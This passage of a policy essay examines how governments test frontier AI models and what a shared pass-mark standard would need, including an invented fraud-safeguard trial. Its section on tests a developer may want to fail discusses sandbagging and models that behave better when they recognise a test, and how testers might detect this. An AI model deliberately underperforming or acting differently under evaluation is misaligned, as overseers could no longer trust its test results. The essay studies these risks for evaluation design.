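A government body can be just as independent when it tests an AI model with public weights. It can download the model, test it without asking anyone and publish what it finds. The AI Security Institute, which is part of a British government department, names two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on its website. It found that they performed about as well in cyber tests as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier.

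The developer of a closed model decides who gets access to it. The US CAISI and the UK AISI both rely on voluntary agreements, so a developer can withdraw without breaking any law. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. It has published some, including a 2025 report on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but it is unclear how many are public. Without a full list, outsiders can't tell whether the published ones are typical.

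Selective publication could matter a great deal if developers have any say in which reports are released. Suppose 10 out of 40 evaluations find a serious problem, and developers agree to publish 90% of the clean reports but only 20% of the others. The public would then see 27 clean reports and 2 bad ones, and would put the rate of serious problems at 7% when it was 25%. There is no evidence that CAISI's reports follow this pattern, but a list of every completed evaluation, even without results, would help to rule it out.

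In September 2026, UK AISI did not get Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release to approved partners. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to submit the model, although it had given access to similar American organisations. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed part of this in a letter to a parliamentary committee, writing that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access at the time of release. The reason UK AISI was left out is unclear. Anonymous British officials spoke to the Financial Times of a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies, but Anthropic had not explained its decision to ITPro.

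Later that month, unnamed sources told Politico that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A senior American official, also unnamed, told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had confirmed the request when ITPro published its article. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, as de Zoete's letter states, but American testers may have gone first, so this doesn't contradict the official.

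On 5 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said on the record that UK AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". This is good evidence that the institute has access to Argon, but Argon is Google's model, and the September reports concerned Anthropic and OpenAI. The Indian Express notes that the announcement did not specify all the models. Narayan also said he was confident that the institute "will be able to test" the latest models, which is weaker than saying it already has them all. So it is unclear whether UK AISI has received Mythos 5.1 or the three models in the Politico report, and no later statement seems to have settled this by 7 October.

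A joint trial would still be possible if the American review came before the British one, since laboratories in a round robin also test the same item one after another. Both laboratories would need to test the same snapshot of the model, and the second would need enough time before release and no knowledge of the first one's results. If one government decides when the other may start, it can also prevent the other from starting at all, so a joint trial would probably need a written commitment from both governments as well as from the developers.

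Governments also have a stake in the results. The malaria partners had little reason to care which company's test came top, whereas the United States regards Chinese AI companies as rivals. This doesn't make CAISI's findings on DeepSeek wrong, and anyone with enough computing power can check them because the weights are public. For closed models, a second government could provide a partial check if it ran the tests itself and could publish a disagreement.

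### Reasons for keeping results secret

Publishing the weaknesses of radiation detectors or AI models can help smugglers or hackers exploit them, a risk that doesn't arise with malaria tests. If a government announced that a certain portal monitor often misses shielded neutron sources, smugglers could look for crossings that use it. This is a legitimate reason to restrict ITRAP+10's vendor reports. Detailed reports on AI models could likewise help an attacker choose the model with the weakest safeguards or copy a prompt that gets around them.

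How much a published result would help an attacker depends on its detail. An attacker who reads that a model can break into a simulated network learns that the attack is possible but still has to carry it out, while one who reads the exact prompt has little left to do. Secrecy about a capability may protect people only briefly, if open models do catch up with closed ones in 4 to 7 months. Secrecy about an unrepaired weakness in a safeguard is easier to justify, because the developer can use the time to fix it.

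Published test items also lose their value once developers can train on them. This was less of a problem for the malaria programme. WHO makes reference samples available to manufacturers, and a company that improves its test until it detects those samples will probably have a test that detects similar infections in patients. A language model that has memorised an answer may be no better at the next question, so AI testers have good reason to keep their questions secret, but that reason does not apply to the scores.

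As long as access is voluntary, keeping results private may also help testers retain it, because a developer that expects embarrassing publicity may stop cooperating. A government that learns something in private may be better off than one that learns nothing. UK AISI, for example, can warn ministers about a dangerous capability without telling the public. This case for privacy is probably right for tests whose main purpose is national security, but it is much weaker for comparative trials, because a comparison that buyers can't read doesn't help them choose.

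### What to publish

Buyers need to know how each product performed. If WHO had identified malaria tests only by letter, a health ministry would have learned that most were poor in 2008 but not which ones to avoid, and the makers of the good ones would have gained nothing. Committees that write standards can often do without product names, but they need to know how many products failed each requirement, by how much, and whether the test method was at fault.

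Testers can publish much of this without releasing the test items. In May 2026, for example, UK AISI published results for a new version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on the institute's cyber range and 3 of 10 on a second simulated network that no model had previously completed (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The results gave the model's name, the number of attempts and the outcome, but little that would show an attacker how to break into a system. A committee could use such figures to judge whether a pass mark was realistic. The figures were less useful to most buyers, because Anthropic had not put the model on general sale.

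In a joint trial, the testers could publish their methods, the names and versions of the models, and summary scores with their uncertainties. They could give the full transcripts to the developers and the participating governments, and release some of the questions after replacing them. If they found a serious weakness in a safeguard, they could do what computer security researchers commonly do, which is to tell the developer first and publish after a fixed period. They would have to set that period beforehand, or the developer could keep asking for more time.

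The developer and the testers should agree on what will be public before anyone has seen a result, so that the developer can't pick the flattering parts afterwards. Testers should also report when a developer withdraws. WHO did something similar when it published a list of the products it had removed, although it warned readers not to infer anything about a product's performance from its absence from the main list.

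Developers would still need a reason to accept such terms. In five of the eight malaria rounds, more makers applied than the laboratory could handle, because a company without a result could hardly sell to the largest buyers. Governments could likewise buy AI services only from developers that take part in trials and accept publication of the results. They probably have less leverage than the malaria buyers, since most of the leading developers' customers are private companies and individuals. Large private buyers such as banks and hospitals could add to that leverage by asking for the same results in their contracts.

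## What a performance standard for frontier AI would have to state

Before governments and banks can write trial results into their contracts, they have to know what result to ask for. People who work on AI use "standard" for three kinds of document: guidance on how to run a test, guidance on how to report one, and a requirement with a pass mark. The radiation-detector standards combined test methods with pass marks. Frontier AI has plenty of guidance on testing and some on reporting, but no published pass mark that the leading developers share.

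### Guidance on testing

In January 2026 NIST published a first public draft of AI 800-2, its voluntary guidance on automated benchmark evaluations. It covers how to choose objectives and benchmarks, run the tests, and analyse and report the results. Comments closed on 31 March, and no final version seems to have appeared. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a Princeton University comment on the draft, argued that evaluators need to make reliability an objective and measure it, as well as accuracy.

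NIST's companion report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. Suppose a model always answers 140 of 200 questions correctly and always fails the other 60. It scores 70% every time a laboratory runs the test, so its benchmark accuracy is known exactly. But if the 200 questions are a random sample from a larger set, the estimate of its generalized accuracy has a 95% margin of error of more than 6 points either way. The model would meet a pass mark of 65% on this test but might miss it on another test drawn from the same set. A standard therefore has to state which kind of accuracy its pass mark refers to.

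In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* set out some general principles that the International Network's members had agreed on. Evaluators should have a clear objective, give enough detail for others to repeat the work, estimate their uncertainty, and present the main findings so that non-specialists can follow them. The members did not agree on how to test whole AI systems, or on whether every test needs a "risk model", a theory of how the thing measured could lead to real harm. Three institutes later published their own answers to some of the open questions. According to UK AISI, France's institute advises evaluators to start from the decision their work will inform and ask what result would change it.

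That is good advice for anyone setting a pass mark, but the International Network has not set one. Its July guidance on automated evaluations leaves out safeguard tests, tests of agents and the interpretation of results, though the network may cover these later.

Formal standards bodies have focused more on organisations than on models. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI, not for what a model must do. According to the network's guidance, Europe's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires developers to show that their model evaluations are valid and reproducible. But the Code lets each developer define how much risk is acceptable.

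### Guidance on reporting

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society in drawing up *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A developer that follows it reports the number of questions, the exact model version, the safeguards switched on during the test, the grading method, the uncertainty and a comparison with human performance. It also reports how long its staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed. If details are too dangerous to publish, the developer gives them to an independent body, such as an AI institute, and publishes a statement from that body.

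One item on the checklist comes close to a pass mark. The developer should state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. This makes a bad score harder to explain away, especially if the developer commits to these criteria before the test. But two developers could set different criteria and both comply. McCaslin and colleagues also make clear that they are judging the quality of the report, not of the test, so a developer could run a poor test and still satisfy the checklist by reporting it well.

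### Whether a shared pass mark exists

Several leading developers have published safety policies that promise stronger precautions when a model reaches certain capability thresholds. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, a model at the "High" level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a model at the "Critical" level could create new ones. The policies describe these thresholds in words, and each company decides which test results show that a model has reached them.

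The American government may have its own criteria, but outsiders can't see them. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had finished a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models on 3 August, but had not disclosed the document, the metrics or when companies would start to use it. Buyers therefore can't use any pass marks the framework contains, nor can independent laboratories test against them.

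In September, leading AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, outside auditors, and a board committee that reads the audits. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed in December to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. These standards could become a shared pass mark if the companies adopt the same ones and publish them, but so far the companies have committed only to having minimum standards.

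### Tests that a developer may want to fail

A detector maker wants a high score, so testers have to stop it from inflating the result. An AI developer may want a low score on a test of dangerous knowledge, because a high one can bring delays, extra precautions and bad publicity. Hiding the questions does little to prevent a deliberately low score, because a model only has to recognise the subject to refuse or give a wrong answer.

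Developers can lower such a score by putting little effort into elicitation, or by reporting results only for a version with its safeguards on. McCaslin and colleagues say the second practice makes a model look less dangerous than it might be once someone gets around the safeguards. A model may also underperform without the developer intending it, which researchers call sandbagging. According to the *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), the latest International AI Safety Report points to evidence that some models are beginning to do this in safety tests.

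Testers can catch crude sandbagging from the score. On 200 questions with four options each, guessing gives about 50 correct answers, with a standard deviation of about 6. A model that gets only 30 right is more than three standard deviations below chance, so it may be identifying the right answers and avoiding them. It may also have mishandled the answer format, as the model in NIST's genome test perhaps did. Testers can't use the score to distinguish a model that deliberately answers at random, or fails only the hardest questions, from one that can't answer them.

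So a standard for dangerous capabilities has to specify the testers' access as well as the test questions. Testers would need a version of the model without safeguards, permission to train it further, and enough time to train and test it. If training on a few dozen examples raises the score sharply, the model probably had the ability already, because so few examples can't teach it much. This testing would be expensive, and failing to find an ability would still not prove that the model lacks it.

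Under a requirement on safeguards, a developer has the usual incentive to score well, because it wants to show that its product refuses dangerous requests. Hidden test items therefore protect the result as they do for a detector. The standard must also limit how often the product refuses harmless requests, or a model that refused everything would pass. The detector standards limit false alarms for the same reason. Models that recognise a test could still behave better in it than in ordinary use. Even so, a first shared pass mark would be much easier to defend for a safeguard than for a dangerous capability.

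### Whether the score supports the claim

A test has construct validity if its score is good evidence for the claim people base on it. This is fairly easy to establish for a detector's alarm time, but harder for "reasoning" or "harmlessness", which nobody can measure directly.

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that 78.2% of the benchmark articles defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

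The choice of questions can narrow what a score means. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam designed to be taken without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how well it would handle larger numbers.

The review covers published academic work up to 2024, and government testers may take more care. Two experts coding the same article agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But a figure as low as 16% would still be worrying after any plausible correction. A committee that adopted one of these benchmarks often couldn't tell whether a model that missed the pass mark by a point had really fallen short.

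In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested validity more directly by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank the models more similarly than benchmarks that measure different things. The researchers grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure and compared the rankings within and between groups.

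Safety benchmarks for the same concept often ranked the models quite differently. Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, since the rankings from reasoning and knowledge benchmarks agreed with each other about as well as rankings within each group did. BBQ-accuracy, a widely used test of social bias, agreed better with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, so it may mostly measure reasoning. It is often the only bias benchmark developers report for a new commercial model.

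These results don't prove that the safety benchmarks are bad. As Desai and colleagues acknowledge, two tests may disagree because they measure different and equally legitimate parts of a broad concept. But if a committee required 90% on "a recognised safety benchmark", a developer could pick the one that suited its model. The committee would do better to test a narrow behaviour, such as giving usable help with a defined kind of fraud. It could then make only a modest claim about a model that passed, but the score would be enough to support that claim.

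### An invented trial

The following trial and its numbers are invented. Three government institutes, A, B and C, compare five AI services sold to the public. The standard has one requirement, in two parts. A service must give usable help in response to fewer than 2% of requests for help with fraud. It must also refuse no more than 5% of similar harmless requests, such as a bank's request for a leaflet warning its customers about scams.

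The committee has to justify the 2% pass mark. Suppose the services suspend an account after ten attempts at fraud. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, someone who makes ten attempts has an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of getting help at least once. With 50 attempts, the chance is 64%. The pass mark means little unless the standard also limits the number of attempts. A persistent fraudster would do better than these figures suggest by learning from each refusal or opening more accounts.

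Each developer names a snapshot and promises to keep selling it for six months. The snapshot has to include the filters and standing instructions as well as the weights, because they produce some of the refusals. The institutes publish a required harness that sets the conversation length, settings and tools. They also publish a description of the kinds of fraud, languages and attack methods they will use. Developers try their service on 20 sample requests to check that the harness works with it, and then may not change anything.

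The institutes write 1,200 requests for help with fraud and 1,200 harmless ones, and keep them secret. They draw 600 of each at random and hold the rest in reserve. They can reuse the drawn requests in a later trial only if the developers run their services in secure enclaves.

An institute passes a service on the fraud requests only if it finds 6 failures or fewer in 600. That is 1%, half the stated limit, which makes it unlikely that a service over the limit will pass by luck. A service with a true failure rate of exactly 2% would have about a 4% chance of passing. One with a rate of 1% would pass 61% of the time, and one with 0.5% would pass 97% of the time. To be confident of passing, a developer therefore has to do much better than the stated limit. The institutes could reduce this margin by using more requests. For the harmless requests, where a mistake does less damage, the standard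 adds no such margin and allows 30 refusals in 600.

Each institute sends all 1,200 requests to all five services and deposits its results with an outsider before seeing anyone else's. The people who judge the answers see codes instead of product names. They have to read all 9,000 answers to fraud requests, which takes 450 hours at three minutes each, or 900 if two people read each answer. Using a judge model and having people check only a tenth of the answers would take less time, but if they found one failure the model had missed among the 60 answers they checked for one service at one institute, that would suggest about ten among all 600, more than the limit allows.

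Suppose that for one service, institute A counts 4 failures, B counts 5 and C counts 14. If all three were finding failures at the same rate, chance would give one of them 14 or more of the 23 failures less than 2% of the time. For such a case, the standard already requires a panel to reread all 23 answers, mixed with others that the institutes accepted, without knowing which institute judged each one. The panel finds that nine of the answers C counted as failures gave only general information of no use to a fraudster. C's count falls to 5, and the service passes because all three counts are now within the limit. If the panel had upheld C's count, the institutes would have checked their set-ups and repeated the test with the reserve requests. If they had still disagreed, they would have published all three counts and given no verdict.

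The institutes publish the name of each service and snapshot, the counts and the method, but not the requests. They tell developers about any serious weakness 60 days before publishing its details. Each verdict expires after six months, or earlier if the developer changes the weights, filters or standing instructions. Finally, the committee revises the standard. If all five services refused too many harmless requests, it must decide whether the pass mark was unrealistic, the requests were ambiguous, or the products need to improve. It publishes its reason for any change. The committees behind the detector standards did not clearly do this after ITRAP+10.

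Testers have already tried several of these steps on AI models, though not together.

| Step | Tried on AI models by late 2026? |
|---|---|
| Shared numerical pass mark | No public example |
| Test of a fixed snapshot | Yes, by UK AISI and METR |
| Promise to keep selling the tested snapshot | No public example |
| Hidden test items | Yes, in NIST's AITE and the enclave pilot |
| Same harness for several developers' models | Yes, by ARC Prize working alone |
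| Same test at several institutes | Partly, in the International Network's joint exercises |
| Results locked before anyone compares them | No public example among AI institutes |
| Disagreement rule set in advance | No public example among AI institutes |
| Results published by product name | Yes, by single institutes, but not in a joint comparison of commercial services |
| Expiry date and revision of a shared pass mark | No public example |

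NIST has also tested complete applications instead of models alone. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with seven applications from five organisations. The pilot combined model testing, red teaming and field testing, in scenarios such as planning meals and avoiding television spoilers. It was useful practice for testing a service as customers use it, though on much easier subjects than fraud.

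The untried steps mostly require institutions to agree, and they need little new technology. They would still be difficult, because developers would have to accept publication and a freeze on their products, and three governments would have to accept a verdict that might embarrass one of their own companies.

### Who could run it

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier models in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. His own company's models would be among those tested. The body would be patterned on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before release in the United States.

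Hassabis's proposal deals with several difficulties that AI trials face. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter, replace those that models had mastered, and eventually write its own hidden tests. Hassabis would also require a board with independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. He leaves the pass mark for the body to decide, which is reasonable in a short essay, but setting it is the hardest part. Frequent updates make it harder still, because the same mark is a stricter requirement on a more difficult test.

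Independence is a bigger concern, because most of the money would probably come from the industry and developers would help design the early tests. An industry levy fixed by law would be safer than contributions that each company could withdraw. The body would also be national, with shared international standards hoped for later, so at first no second laboratory would check its results.

Industry funding is tempting because the public alternative is weak. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) put the budget of CAISSI, the American testing centre formerly called CAISI, at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In November the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two unnamed former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to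 a White House office.

Fortune (2026) listed Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among those who endorsed Hassabis's plan. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis wanted the body to start work before the end of the year. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, noted a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal. Under the voluntary accord that followed in September, companies police themselves with the help of auditors. No body like the one Hassabis described seems to have begun testing by early December.

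Car safety ratings offer a different model. Euro NCAP, the European New Car Assessment Programme, has crash-tested new cars since 1997 and gives each a star rating. According to RAC's *What is Euro NCAP?*, the Rover 100 got one star that year, sales collapsed and the maker withdrew it a year later. The Rover 100 and several other popular cars that did badly had met the legal safety standards. A rating can therefore push makers well past a legal minimum if buyers care about it.

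Euro NCAP reviews its criteria every three years and publishes the performance needed for each star level in advance, so that makers know what to aim for. Euro NCAP's *69th Stapp Keynote Presentation* (2025) counts ratings more than six years old as expired, a group that included 16% of the new cars registered in the EU and the United Kingdom in one quarter of 2025. AI trials could copy all three practices, but with intervals of months instead of years.

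Euro NCAP's *InReview 2025* reports that 98% of the models it tested that year scored at least four stars. This is good for drivers, but it makes the rating less useful for telling cars apart. Carmakers have also engineered cars to suit the specific tests. Smy, an Australian motoring journalist, reports that Euro NCAP plans to respond with a wider range of test scenarios, some based on real-world data.

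Ratings may have less effect on AI safeguards than on car safety. People pay for a car with five stars because it protects them and their families. A company that buys an AI service gains little if the service refuses to help a stranger commit fraud, and it may even prefer one that refuses less. Euro NCAP has a similar problem with pedestrians, whom the buyer doesn't pay to protect, so it counts their safety towards the overall rating. An AI rating could likewise combine safeguards with qualities that customers want, such as reliability, and withhold the top grade from any service with weak safeguards.

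Graded assurance addresses the separate question of how far readers can trust a verdict. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels for audits of AI companies. At the lowest, which they consider the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the highest, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible. A trial could borrow the idea by printing the testers' level of access beside each result. In the invented trial, a service might pass with only a low level of assurance because the institutes could not confirm that customers get the snapshot the institutes tested. Readers would have to remember that a high level reflects strong evidence and does not mean the product is safe.

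### Objections to setting a standard now

Some people worry, with good reason, that early standards will lock in immature methods, since many benchmarks lack basic evidence of validity. A committee that had adopted FrontierMath Tier 4 in 2025 would have adopted its faulty problems too. Once laws and contracts cite a threshold, people whose products pass have an interest in keeping it.

A committee can limit the damage by putting the parts that should change quickly in an annex. The main standard could keep the same requirement, statistical rule and terms of publication for several years, while testers revise the test items, attack methods and harness in the annex for every round. A new annex could make the same pass mark harder or easier to meet, so it needs as much scrutiny as a change to the mark.

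Waiting also has a drawback, since developers use their own thresholds in the meantime. The objection seems right about pass marks for dangerous capabilities, because nobody yet knows how to convert a score into a level of risk. It is much weaker against a reporting standard, which does little harm if incomplete, and against a voluntary trial of one narrow safeguard.

Standards can also protect established companies from competitors. Baker Botts reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat". Large developers can hire lawyers and test engineers, and get through a 30-day wait, more easily than a new company can. They are also more likely to have staff on the committee that writes the requirements. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, but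 a small company would lose that exemption once it built a model good enough to compete.

Much of this depends on who pays for the tests and who writes the standard. Governments could fund the tests, publish the test harness so that small companies can practice, and limit how many committee seats developers hold. Buyers and independent experts would need enough votes to stop the largest developers from tailoring the requirements to their own products.

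Open-weight models raise a harder problem of fairness. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards, so a buyer would learn little about such a model from the requirement in the invented trial. Failing all open models for that reason would leave the market to companies that sell closed services, but testing them with their safeguards in place would give buyers misleading reassurance. The detector standards put different kinds of product in separate classes. A committee could likewise apply the same test to companies that host open models as to any other service provider, and write a separate standard for what the downloadable weights can do without safeguards. For that standard, it would again have to decide how much dangerous capability is too much, and it does not yet have a defensible pass mark.
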